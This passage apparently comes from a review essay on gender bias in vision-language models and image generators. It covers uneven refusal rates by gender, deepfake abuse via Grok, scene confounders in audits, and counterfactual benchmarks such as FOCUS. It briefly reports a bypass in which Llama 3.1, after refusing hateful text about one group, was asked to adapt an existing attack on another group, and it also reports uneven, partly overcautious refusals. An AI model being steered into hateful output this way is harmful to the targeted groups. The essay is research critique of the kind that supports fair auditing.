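|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 96% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% | 95% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% | 72% |

Two detectors made significantly more mistakes on women. The third made by far the most mistakes but divided them evenly between women and men, so filtering nudity evidently doesn't require unequal treatment. All three detectors flagged the same 81 artworks, 93% of which showed at least one woman. That figure overstates the disparity, because the collection held about four times as many female nudes as male ones and a neutral filter would have produced about 80%.

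A gap of about 3 points is also far smaller than those in Balestri's table. It could grow in practice if a product applied several such checks in a row or set a lower threshold for blocking. But Riccio and colleagues had to use public detectors in place of companies' private ones, and painters may have posed women and men differently. The study shows that off-the-shelf filters can be biased by gender, but not that this bias explains any particular assistant's refusals.

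### What the tests of 2026 compare

The June 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 are both long out of date, so newer tests would be valuable. Several studies from 2026 confirm that models that handle images still refuse selectively, but these studies group people by ethnicity or sexual orientation, not by gender.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, showed six models generated pictures of people from five ethnic groups and asked neutrally worded questions about them. Four of the models refused at most 2.2% of the time. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of questions about Asian people and 35% of those about Black people, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. The gaps persisted when the researchers used photographs instead. Each group's 1,000 responses came from ten pictures, so the real sample is much smaller than it appears,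 as in Balestri's work. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

In the most recent study, *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two commercial models to edit 1,002 computer-generated faces so that each person looked, for example, "Hispanic and gay". Google's model almost never refused. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused between 17% and 30% of requests, depending on which collection the face came from. It refused more often when the request said "gay" than when it said "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or White ones. It sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled the same request for the same face. The team used perceived-gender labels only to balance the set of faces and did not compare refusals for women and men, although the data would have allowed it.

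Tests of written requests add little evidence on this question. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of requests, including 44% of those about race and 30% of those about religion. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed on only 0.3%, so not all current image tools refuse often. One of the neutral requests that Nano Banana 2 always refused was about Bangladesh's "social environment toward women", but the benchmark files it under race. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of text models, mentions that refusal rates differed between the gender versions of its requests. But it focuses on persuasive style, and it dropped ten requests to compare ten models on the same set.

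Nobody appears to have published a test in 2026 that compares how often models refuse when given matched pictures of women and men, so it is an open question whether current assistants restrict pictures of women more.

### When unequal refusal is protection

Defenders of stricter rules reply that women face greater risks. Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures or videos of real people, mostly target women. Balestri cites research to this effect, including a 2019 report by the company Deeptrace. He also lists the controversy over deepfakes among the likely reasons for the gap he found.

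This reply became much stronger in early 2026, when people used Grok, xAI's assistant on the social network X, to undress people in pictures. In January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation after what it called "deeply concerning reports", which also involved sexualized images of children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes the reports as widespread and as concerning both adults and minors. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that still found such material on the platform. The Labour MP Jess Asato went to court over sexualized images of herself, seeking an order that would compel xAI to build permanent safeguards,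 according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

Regulators have also described the problem in terms of gender. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and presented the measures as protection for women and girls. An October update from Ofcom (2026) again covered the Grok investigation. A company watching this would have good reason to err on the side of refusing.

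A safety rule can protect women and also restrict content about them more, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a tool receives 1,000 requests for sexualized pictures of women, of which 10% are abusive, and 1,000 for such pictures of men, of which 2% are. A rule that blocks any category with more than 5% abuse would stop 100 abusive pictures of women, but it would also refuse 900 legitimate requests about women. It would block no requests about men, so 20 abusive pictures of men would get through. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much worse an abusive picture is than a mistaken refusal, and for a victim the difference may be very large.

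However, gender is a crude signal of deepfake abuse. A deepfake is abusive because it shows an identifiable person who did not agree to it. A rule against sexualizing real people without consent would cover most of these victims, and men too, while still allowing paintings of imaginary women. Neither Balestri's requests nor the request for a "sexy woman" named anyone, so refusing them protects no identifiable victim. A company might still argue that its systems cannot reliably tell real people from invented ones.

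Nobody, however, has a legitimate interest in equal access to instructions for killing, so the fault in ChatGPT-4o's results on violence is its 80% acceptance rate for requests about men. Refusing only the request about a woman also does little to protect her, because such instructions rarely depend on the victim's gender. Khorramrouz and Levy found a similar loophole for hateful text. When Llama 3.1 refused to attack one group but had already written the same attack on another, they asked it to adapt that text to the first group, and human annotators judged about 90% of these attempts successful.

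Gemini's gap was narrower partly because it accepted more requests about violence against women. That rate rose from 0% to 47%, while the rate for men rose from 80% to 93%. Balestri doubts that this counts as progress, and he seems right. A smaller gap is an improvement only if the content was acceptable to begin with. Content about killing is not, but mild sexual content between adults plausibly is. ChatGPT-4o had the same 80-point gap for that sexual content, where the case for protection is much weaker.

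## The case that audits measure the scene and not the gender

Some researchers argue that confounders such as objects and backgrounds distort most audits based on photographs. On this view, a measured gap may come from the auditor's choice of photographs, and a company that trained its model to ignore gender would be fixing the wrong problem.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues make this case most fully in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025). They build on *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), in which Meister, Zhao and colleagues found cues to gender throughout two large photo collections, COCO and OpenImages. The cues range from the average color of a picture to the pose and position of the people in it. Meister and colleagues concluded that removing all of them is largely infeasible, partly because a model may need some of them to recognize objects.

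### How a gap can arise without gender

The argument has three steps. In photographs, gender goes with certain objects, colors and backgrounds. These features affect a model's answers. A gap between women and men can therefore appear even if the model takes no notice of gender. For a perceived gender $g$ and a scene feature $b$,

$$p(\text{yes} \mid g) = \sum_b p(\text{yes} \mid g, b)\, p(b \mid g).$$

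The first factor is how readily the model answers "yes" about a person of that gender in that setting. The second is how often pictures of people of that gender show the setting, which depends on the image collection, not the model.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is this person caring?" for 50% of people in kitchens and 20% of people elsewhere, whatever their gender. If 60% of the women and 30% of the men in a collection are in kitchens, the model will answer "yes" for 38% of the women and 29% of the men, a yes-gap of −9 percentage points. In a collection with the shares reversed, the same model would have a gap of +9 points. An auditor who compared only people in kitchens would find no gap.

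### Guessing gender from everything else

To test the first step, Hirota and colleagues trained classifiers to guess gender in four image collections often used in bias tests. Each classifier received only one input: a list of detected objects, the picture with the person blacked out, a version shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels that kept little but color, or a similarly coarse grid meant to capture lighting. The sets held equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

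| Collection | Objects | Background | Color | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76% | 61% | 56% | 51% |
| FACET | 71% | 62% | 57% | 50% |
| MIAP | 73% | 58% | 58% | 52% |
| PHASE | 81% | 66% | 68% | 60% |

The first step of the argument clearly holds, but the "objects" include clothing. The paper's example of an object list contains a tennis racket, a tennis ball, a skirt and a shoe, and a skirt is part of how a person presents their gender. Some of the 71% to 81% accuracy must come from what people wear, and it is unclear how much would remain without clothing. The background figures have a similar problem, since the blacked-out area still shows where the person stood and how much of the picture they filled.

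### Masking, blurring and recoloring

In the second step, the researchers altered the pictures and repeated the audit. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, blurred the background with a radius of 10, 25 or 40, or shifted the hue or brightness by up to 30 units on a 255-unit scale. People shown samples of the most heavily altered pictures still named the labeled gender at least 99.5% of the time.

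Six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then answered questions about the same traits, skills and occupations as in the 22-model audit. The measure was the relative change in the yes-gap:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \left| \frac{\text{gap before} - \text{gap after}}{\text{gap before}} \right|.$$

Weak blurring shifted LLaVA-OneVision's gap by 166% on COCO-gender, and mPLUG-Owl3's by 175%. Masking a tenth of the objects shifted InternVL-2.5's gap by 49% on MIAP and Qwen2-VL's by 41% on FACET. Changes in hue shifted the gap by at most 26%, and changes in brightness by less than 10%. Hirota and colleagues conclude that current evaluations measure how models respond to incidental features "rather than actual gender bias".

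The contrast with lighting is meant to support this, because lighting was the feature least connected with gender. But lighting is a weak control because the strongest brightness change was only about 12% of the scale. That is mild compared with heavily blurring the background, and a larger alteration of any kind would probably move the answers more. Across all features and collections, the correlation between how well a feature revealed gender and how far altering it moved the gap was only 0.31, so the link with gender accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the shifts.

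The mathematical argument also predicts that altering a feature unrelated to gender will not change the result, but it assumes that the altered pictures have the same mix of features as the originals. Blurring violates this assumption because it produces a kind of picture that was rare among the originals. A model might treat women and men differently only when the background is sharp, in which case blurring would change the gender gap even if both groups had appeared in identical settings.

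### Large percentages of small gaps

Measured as relative change, a gap that grows from 1 percentage point to 2 has changed by 100%, while one that grows from 10 points to 11 has changed by 10%, although the difference for users is the same size. The measure also ignores direction. A gap that falls from 1 point to zero has changed by 100%, so doubling a bias and removing it get the same score.

Hirota and colleagues saw part of this problem and left out 5 of the 24 combinations of model and collection because the original gap was below half a point. The remaining gaps are still small. The *Supplementary Material for Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) lists them, with positive values where the model answered "yes" more often for men:

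| Model and collection | Alteration | Gap before | Gap after | Shift in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | Weak blur | −0.92 | −2.53 | 1.61 | 175% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | Weak blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 166% |
| InternVL-2.5, MIAP | 10% of objects masked | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 10% of objects masked | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 41% |
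| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | Weak blur | 3.82 | 4.92 | 1.10 | 29% |

The 166% change is a shift of less than 2 points. The last row has a larger shift than the two rows above it but a smaller percentage, because its gap started out larger. No alteration in the study moved any model's gap by more than about 2.1 points.

The gaps are so small partly because each figure summarizes 81 questions. The published values can be positive or negative, so gaps in opposite directions presumably cancel out. A model that favored men by 10 points on half the questions and women by 10 points on the other half would score zero. A small overall gap is poor evidence that a model treats women and men alike, and a poor base for calculating percentages.

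The same problem affects the finding that alterations change the ranking of models. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased when the researchers masked objects. But three of the five models in that comparison started within 0.07 points of each other, and Qwen2-VL rose by only about half a point. The ranking was already imprecise before the masking. This does support a narrower version of the researchers' warning, that nobody should choose a product based on such a ranking.

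### Which way the gaps moved

The direction of the shifts is more informative than their size. The strongest background blur widened the gap in 13 of the 19 combinations, although it should have narrowed the gap if the background had been producing it. Masking 30% of the objects narrowed the gap in 14 combinations. No alteration reversed which gender any of the 19 gaps favored.

The researchers also had five CLIP-type models rank pictures for phrases such as "a photo of a doctor", and measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from an even split between women and men. The strongest masking reduced the skew in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, and the strongest blur increased it in 19. The shifts are also easier to take seriously because the skew was substantial from the start. In the most sensitive case, weak blurring raised the larger group's share of the top results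 from roughly 60% to 64%.

These results suggest that objects, including clothes, account for part of the measured bias, while backgrounds more often reduce it. When the background is blurred, little but the person remains visible, and the measured difference between women and men tends to grow. This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that the audits measure the scene instead of gender, and fits better with several influences that partly offset each other. However, blurring and masking also make pictures look unnatural, so some of the change in measured bias may come from the editing itself.

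Other evidence supports this. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between a favorable and an unfavorable word for generated faces on a plain white background. Gender mattered less than age or body type, but the published measure still corresponds to a difference of about 6 points between women and men on an average question. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the faces in photographs, and group differences persisted.

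### Full pictures and crops

The 2025 study borrowed its questions from the 22-model audit, *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, but does not refute it, because the audit used different pictures and raised the problem of confounders itself. Two of the audit's five sets of 1,000 pictures showed faces, one with a narrow margin and the other with a wider one. For two more sets, drawn from MIAP and PHASE, the researchers cropped the pictures to boxes that annotators had drawn around each person. Hirota and colleagues also took pictures from MIAP and PHASE, among other collections, but kept them whole.

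The supplementary material gives two reasons for this choice: assistants in use are rarely given pictures of isolated people, and cropping removes context they would normally use. These are good reasons to study whole pictures. But shifts measured on whole pictures can't be applied to the earlier audit, which used crops with much of the background removed. The objection still partly applies to that audit, because the crops contained clothing, hair and whatever the person was holding. Repeating the alterations on the crops would show how much these details matter.

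### When an apron triggers the stereotype

Even a gap that comes entirely from the scene can be unfair. Suppose a model judges anyone in an apron to be a poor leader, and users upload more pictures of women in aprons than of men in aprons. More women than men will then be judged poor leaders, even though the model would judge a man in an apron the same way.

An audit can estimate the effect of apparent gender alone, which is what would change if the same person, in the same clothes and place, looked like the other gender. It can also measure the overall difference in how models treat women and men as they actually appear. Differences in clothes and setting distort the estimate of gender's effect, but they are part of the overall difference. Hirota and colleagues want to isolate the effect of gender, yet they chose whole pictures because these resemble actual use, which is a reason to measure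 the overall difference. If people will use assistants on pictures that show others in context, differences that come from context will reach users.

Their objection still matters for the second question, but in a different way. COCO-gender has about twice as many pictures of men as of women, and nobody designed it to match the pictures people show an assistant. A gap that depends on how often women appear in kitchens in COCO may be larger, smaller or reversed among a product's users. The remedy would also differ, because training a model to treat women and men alike would not stop it from responding less favorably to pictures with aprons.

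Kolli and colleagues changed one feature of a generated person at a time and found that models react to clothing. Worn or distressed clothes typically shifted the chance of a favorable word by 17 points, and formal business wear shifted it by 12. Some of that shift may come from the framing, because the clothing pictures showed the whole body and the originals showed only the head and shoulders. About 15 features accounted for nearly 80% of all the change they measured.

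Some features also had opposite effects for men and women. Multiple piercings made the models' judgments of men 2.3 points less favorable and their judgments of women 1.1 points more favorable. Long hair worked similarly. An auditor who accounts for such features therefore won't find a single effect of gender. For example, the gap between men and women would differ between people with piercings and people without them.

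### Sensitivity figures beside bias scores

Hirota and colleagues do not think anyone can build a collection free of incidental features. They propose that auditors publish the bias score along with its sensitivity, which is its average relative change when the auditor alters the pictures. In their example, a model with a yes-gap of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% counts as "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%.

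The example doesn't support that verdict. A gap of 5 points that moves by 10% lies between 4.5 and 5.5 points. A gap of 3 points that moves by 50% lies between 1.5 and 4.5. The second model is harder to measure, but on these figures it is never more biased than the first. The researchers also suggest combining both numbers into one score,

$$\beta = \text{bias} \times (1 + \alpha \Delta),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how heavily instability counts. With the sensitivities written as 0.1 and 0.5 and $\alpha = 1$, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second still looks better. The order only flips if $\alpha$ exceeds 2, and nothing in the data determines the right value.

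The underlying idea is still sound. An auditor could report the signed gap in percentage points, with a confidence interval, for the original pictures and for each altered version. Readers would then see that LLaVA-OneVision's gap went from 1.1 to 3.0 points in favor of women, which is more useful than "166%". The supplementary tables already come close to this but lack the intervals.

So far, researchers have taken up the warning more than the proposal. The clearest example is a follow-up with the same first author, *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026), which identifies background and objects as a flaw in earlier tests that ask models to describe a picture. The new test uses close-up faces and doesn't ask about the person. The model receives the face as a photo of its user, along with an unrelated task such as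 writing a story about an imaginary character. The researchers set aside differences in the character's gender, which could be harmless personalization, and count systematic differences in other traits, such as occupation or education, as bias. All 20 models they tested showed some such bias.

Their main results list a bias score for each model but no sensitivity figure. They tested the effect of the scene separately on one model, InternVL3-14B, by comparing the words it used for close-up faces with those it used for everyday photographs. The words changed much less when the model wrote stories than when it described the pictures. This is reassuring about the method, but one would also expect it, since the story task gives the model little reason to mention the picture. The comparison measures the vocabulary as a whole, so it can't show whether the gap between women and men would have stayed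 the same with a different background.

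## Can a set of pictures isolate gender?

To measure how gender alone affects a model's output, an auditor would need two pictures that differ only in gender, such as the same doctor in the same ward, shown once as a woman and once as a man. That pair can't be photographed, so auditors have balanced ordinary photographs by gender, generated matching scenes, edited the gender of generated people and, most recently, edited only the faces in real photographs. The later methods hold more of the picture constant but introduce errors that an unedited photograph wouldn't have.

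All of these sets include doctors or surgeons, so the sets can be compared on one occupation. The studies from before 2025 are now mainly of interest for their methods, because the models they tested are long out of date.

### Balanced photographs

VisoGender, a set of 690 photographs collected by Hall and colleagues, balances the number of women and men but controls little else. For each occupation, such as doctor, it has ten pictures of one person with an object, such as a stethoscope, and 20 of a professional with another person, such as a patient, with five for each combination of genders. The photographs come from search engines and free image sites, so the women might smile more than the men or work in different rooms.

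Annotators have labeled each professional's gender, so the choice between "her" and "his" has a correct answer. A gap between the genders therefore shows how accurately a model identifies each one in a scene, not what it associates with women and men.

Across all occupations, CLIP chose the right pronoun for 92% of people shown alone. When the picture showed two people of different genders, it was right only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and it did 35 percentage points better for feminine-looking professionals than for masculine-looking ones. These figures imply that it was right for about 54% of feminine-looking professionals and 19% of masculine-looking ones, so it chose "her" for about 81% of the masculine-looking professionals. Most likely, it often matched the pronoun to the patient or customer. If so, much of the gap comes from CLIP misidentifying the professional.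 BLIP-2, a model that writes captions, was right 60% of the time on the same two-person pictures and did 9 points better for masculine-looking professionals.

The set is also too small to show much about doctors in particular. With five photographs of each kind, one mistake changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points.

To balance the set, Hall and colleagues dropped occupations for which they couldn't find enough pictures of every combination. For example, they couldn't find five suitable photographs of a woman plumber with a male client. Another drawback of balancing is that this rule tends to remove the jobs whose online pictures are most lopsided by gender, where one would most expect a model to have learned a stereotype.

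### One scene with four people

Generating pictures solves the shortage of suitable ones. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used the image generator Midjourney to create PAIRS, a set of 50 scenes with four versions each. The four versions show a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, one in each. The researchers started from one good picture of a scene and requested close variations until they had all four.

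In one PAIRS scene, a person wears scrubs in a hospital, and the model is asked to choose whether they are a doctor or a nurse. Neither answer is correct, so Fraser and Kiritchenko accept two kinds of unbiased behavior. A model can decline or choose at random, or it can rely on another cue in the picture, as long as it treats all four people the same way. This makes PAIRS a more direct test of stereotypes than VisoGender.

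All four models in the study, which dated from 2023, chose the male-dominated job more often for men across 20 such scenes. They also all tended to call the men in scrubs doctors and the women nurses. But the result for doctors comes from a single scene, with two pictures of men, two of women and three tries at each. Fraser and Kiritchenko caution that results for individual scenes are not robust.

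They also concede that the four versions of a scene differ in small details, but argue that if such details make a model more biased, this is a problem too. That may be a fair criticism of the model, but it doesn't show that gender caused the difference. The effects of these details should partly cancel out over 20 scenes if the details are random, but not if Midjourney added them systematically, for instance by lighting women more softly.

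### Counterfactual pictures in bulk

Making 200 pictures by trial and error and checking them by hand is slow. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *SocialCounterfactuals*. In 2024, Howard and colleagues analyzed 57 million chatbot responses to these pictures.

Researchers wrote captions that differ only in the words for the person, such as "an Asian female doctor" and "a Black male doctor". An image generator often produces a completely different scene when a single word changes. To prevent this, they used Prompt-to-Prompt, which shares the generator's attention maps between pictures. These maps record which word affects which part of the picture. More sharing makes the pictures more alike, but too much can prevent the intended change. The right amount varies, so they generated 100 versions of every set with different amounts of sharing. They kept 170,832 of the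 resulting 5.4 million pictures, or about 3%.

CLIP did most of the filtering. It kept pictures that matched their captions and resembled the rest of their set, then kept only sets in which it could recognize the intended gender and race in enough of the pictures. The supplementary material to *SocialCounterfactuals* (2024) reports errors found before that last step. In a sample of 1,200 pictures, people could not tell the gender of the person shown in 5.2%, usually because the person faced away. The generator failed to draw a requested woman in 2.2% of the sample and a requested man in 0.8%. For Middle Eastern women, the failure rate was 12%. In another check, the generator produced no male midwives or maids.

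Some differences between groups also had nothing to do with the person's appearance. The generator drew White, Black and Latino "football players" playing American football and players from other groups playing soccer. Pediatricians and audiologists all looked like generic doctors in coats or scrubs. The generator's stereotypes therefore influenced which comparisons were possible.

In the test for doctors, each model ranked the pictures for a neutral query about a doctor, and the researchers examined the top 12. The pool held equal numbers of pictures from 12 groups defined by race and gender, so an even result would contain one picture from each group. Four of the six models returned mostly men. Of these, OpenCLIP favored Asian men, and the other three favored Indian men. CLIP returned slightly more women than men but no Black women.

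Twelve pictures are very few for 12 groups. The study's main measure takes the group with the largest excess:

$$\text{MaxSkew} = \max_g \ln \frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the results}}{\text{fair share of group } g}.$$

On a set of test occupations, CLIP averaged 1.02, which means that the most favored group typically had about 2.8 times its fair share. Twelve pictures drawn at random from an even pool would also average about 1.0, because chance alone usually puts two or three pictures from the same group into the results. CLIP's average is therefore no evidence of a systematic preference, while ALIP's 1.40 is higher than chance would explain. This comparison with chance is rough, because real searches tend to rank near-identical pictures together and so are not random draws. CLIP also selected the pictures on which it was then tested, which further complicates the interpretation.

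*GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses generated pictures of people at work and an editing program that changes each person's gender, following instructions such as "turn her into a male". It has 34,581 pairs of questions about 177 occupations, made from 5,924 pairs of pictures. Each question offers two similar jobs, one held mostly by men in the United States and one mostly by women, such as surgeon and surgical technologist. The study measured how much the probability a model assigns to the correct job changed with the pictured person's gender.

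Editing can leave traces, such as unnaturally smooth skin. An auditor who compared original men with edited women would mix up the effect of gender with the effect of editing. Xiao and colleagues therefore edited in both directions. Suppose that looking like a man raises the probability of "surgeon" by $\delta$, and that any edit lowers it by $e$. The difference between original men and edited women is then $\delta + e$, and the difference between edited men and original women is $\delta - e$. The average is

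$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\delta + e) + (\delta - e)\right] = \delta.$$

The traces cancel if they are the same in both directions, but not if, for example, the program gave women makeup but changed men in some other way.

Across 15 open models, changing the gender moved the probability by about 3 points on average. The largest changes were 31 points for surgeons and surgical technologists and 37 points for dentists and dental hygienists. The average over hundreds of pairs can therefore be small even when the bias in a few of them is severe.

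More accurate models tended to be more biased. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is probably inevitable, because a model that fits real-world data better also learns its biases. Part of the explanation may simply be that some inaccurate models ignore the picture, so they can hardly treat women and men differently. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B changed by 96 points when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, so it must have chosen the same letter almost every time. Its bias score of 1.9 points is therefore no sign of fairness.

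The main version of the test also named the person's gender in the question. A second version said only "person", so that only the picture indicated gender, and a third named the gender but grayed out the person. Biases in these two versions were similar across occupations, with an average correlation of 0.77, which suggests that the language model is an important source of the bias. But even the third version included a picture. *Melange* (2026), a newer synthetic benchmark, reports that the earlier work it reviews lacks matched text-only and picture-only versions of the same ambiguous scene.

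### Changing only the face

For FOCUS, published in January 2026, Chen and colleagues chose eight real photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They then used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of five race categories and two genders. This gave 480 pictures, 80 for each occupation.

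The instructions required the editor to preserve the background, body, pose, clothing, expression and approximate age. The editor could change hairstyle and accessories where the new face would otherwise look odd. All ten versions went through the editor, including the one that matched the original person's race and gender, so every comparison in the audit is between edited pictures.

The edits stayed mostly within the face, where the average change was about six times as large as in the rest of the picture. The researchers checked a subset with GPT-4o, which recognized the intended gender every time and the intended race in 98% of cases.

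FOCUS comes closest to the impossible pair of photographs that differ only in gender, since the ten doctors in a set share the same real coat and room. But people also perceive gender from clothes and body shape, which FOCUS keeps fixed. A difference in the answers therefore shows only the effect of a masculine or feminine face on an otherwise unchanged body.

### Three tasks with different answers

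The accompanying test, REFLECT, uses these pictures in three tasks. In one, the model sees two versions of the same photograph and must pick the person who looks more likely to have a higher income, the one who looks more educated, or the one it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Each question covers 2,160 pairs. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the model refused to answer or changed its choice.

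In the socioeconomic guesses, the model is given a picture of one person and chooses from six salary brackets or four levels of education. In the salary task, it acts as a hiring manager and names an annual salary, given a picture, a job title and a short biography with neutral pronouns. Combining 80 pictures with 50 biographies gave 4,000 cases per occupation.

The table shows which gender received the higher or more favorable answer.

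| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people: income | Men | Men | Men | Men |
| Two people: education | Men | Men | Mixed | Mixed |
| Two people: comfort in approaching | Women | Women | Women | Women |
| One person: salary bracket | Men | Men | Men | Men |
| One person: education level | Women | Not stated | Women | Men |
| Salary with biography | No clear gap | No clear gap | No clear gap | Not reported |

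A fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, kept repeating the same option in the socioeconomic guesses, so its results there are of little use. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already had successors when the paper appeared.

The choice between two people produced by far the starkest results. The ten groups form 45 pairings. On the income question, one group won more than 90% of the time in 79% of these pairings with Gemini and in 71% with GPT-5. White men often came out ahead, while Black women lost to almost everyone. On the question about directions, only 3% of pairings were this lopsided with Gemini. The researchers had to discard 35% of the comparisons for that question, mostly because the models refused to answer.

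The results are this stark partly because the task forces a choice, which turns even a very slight lean into a win. The model is also told to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes, so a model that picks the man may be following instructions by describing a common prejudice.

Given the same pictures, GPT-5 tended to pick men as more educated when it chose between two people, but assigned women higher levels of education when it saw one person at a time. The single-person question also omitted the instruction to imagine society's view, so either the instruction or the format could have caused the reversal.

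The evidence from the socioeconomic guesses is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers repeatedly resampled their photographs to test how much the results depended on the particular ones they used. When models chose between two people, the gender effect remained distinguishable from zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question. When models guessed about one person, the average gap remained distinguishable from zero in only one of eight.

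Chen and colleagues put more weight on a second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which captures any difference between two sets of answers, not just a difference in their averages. By this measure, gender mattered in all eight combinations. However, the divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two sets match exactly, so chance differences alone will push it above zero. An interval that excludes zero is therefore much weaker evidence here than it would be for a difference in averages.

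In the salary task, none of the three models with published results showed a significant gender effect across all occupations (p = 0.08 for Gemini, 0.13 for Llama and 0.35 for GPT-5). Of the 18 tests for single occupations, three had p-values below 0.05, compared with about one expected by chance. These were the tests for cooks with Llama, and for cooks and lawyers with Gemini. For doctors, no model showed a significant gender effect, although Llama and GPT-5 showed weak signs of a race effect, with p-values of about 0.04.

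The difference between the tasks may arise because the salary-bracket question does not specify the person's job. A model might take a woman in a white coat for a nurse, much as the older models did with women in scrubs, and place her in a lower bracket without assuming that female doctors earn less than male doctors. Giving the model a job title and a biography removes most of that ambiguity. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also used only eight photographs of doctors, so they could have missed a modest gap in the salary task.

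In tests of Gemini, the salary divergence for women and men was roughly twice as large with VisBias, an earlier set of ordinary photographs, as with FOCUS. For education, it was five to eight times as large. This fits the evidence that objects and backgrounds contribute to the gaps in ordinary photographs. The comparison doesn't isolate their contribution, though, because the two sets also show different people.

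### What the editor leaves behind

The editor may not comply with an instruction to change nothing but the face. In 12% of the FOCUS pictures, the person's expression differed from that in most other versions of the same photograph. This could matter for the question about directions, since a smile makes anyone look more approachable. When Chen and colleagues repeated that test without the affected pictures, the order of preferences barely changed (a correlation of 0.94), but the win rates moved by an average of 7 points.

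They report no comparable check for age, although they acknowledge that an edit may make someone look older or younger. This omission is significant because Kolli and colleagues found that age affects models' judgments more than gender does.

An edit can also put a woman's face on a man's body. To see whether this mismatch explained the salary guesses, the researchers separately analyzed the pictures in which face and body matched. The gender gap was 0.112 for matching pictures and 0.148 for mismatched ones, so they conclude that mismatches are not the main cause of the gap. That seems right, but the check loses the main advantage of FOCUS because it compares women's faces in photographs of women with men's faces in photographs of men, so the clothes and rooms differ again. The larger gap for mismatched pictures could come from the mismatch itself, or from original photographs of women that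 happened to suggest a higher salary.

As a harder test, the researchers remade 120 of the pictures with a second editor, OpenAI's gpt-5-image, and repeated the socioeconomic guesses. In GPT-5's salary guesses, the gender gap in each occupation had the same direction with both editors. For Gemini and Qwen, the direction matched only half the time, no better than chance. Each occupation had just ten pictures per gender in this test, so small gaps could easily change direction. The overall divergence was more stable. Still, I would not trust a claim about how one of these models guesses the salaries of male and female lawyers, for example, if it were based on pictures from a single editor.

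Individual answers could change even without a new editor. When the researchers mirrored the pictures, 18% of the salary guesses and 9% of the education guesses changed, but the differences between groups did not change significantly. Averages over many pictures may therefore be informative even when a comparison of two pictures of doctors would not be.

More control has generally meant less variety or less realism. VisoGender uses real photographs, but its women and men differ in uncontrolled ways. The large generated sets cover far more jobs but depend on what a generator can draw. FOCUS combines real scenes with close control but relies on only 48 original photographs. Thoughtworks' *Cultural Counterfactuals* instead inserts generated people into real scenes, which preserves the setting but not the body or the clothes. Since the weaknesses differ, a gap that appears in several kinds of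 sets is more convincing than a very precise result from one. Across several kinds of sets, models from 2023 and 2024 tended to identify men as doctors and women as their assistants, but no one has yet repeated all of these designs on a current model.

### Two labels for everyone

All of these sets sort people into women and men. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested adding "nonbinary" as a label. Five image generators drew pictures from prompts that did not mention gender, software located the people in them, and the model InternVL2-8B labeled each person. It chose "nonbinary" for 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about one in 17,000.

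The researchers therefore kept two categories. They explain that image generators don't draw features that clearly indicate a non-binary gender, and that models like InternVL2-8B tend not to use that label. The count cannot separate these two causes. A more basic problem is that non-binary people have no particular look, so a labeling model that used the category more often would not necessarily be more accurate. It might just have learned a stereotype about short hair and loose clothes.

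InternVL2-8B matched the human labels on 228 of 229 VisoGender photographs of one person. It can therefore reproduce the judgments of annotators who had two categories to choose from, but this result doesn't show how it handles androgynous faces.

Filtering the pictures makes the problem worse. SocialCounterfactuals and GenderBias-VL both used CLIP to remove pictures in which the intended gender was not recognizable enough. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes people whose appearance is ambiguous. The measured gap between people who look clearly feminine and people who look clearly masculine may overstate the typical difference among real users.

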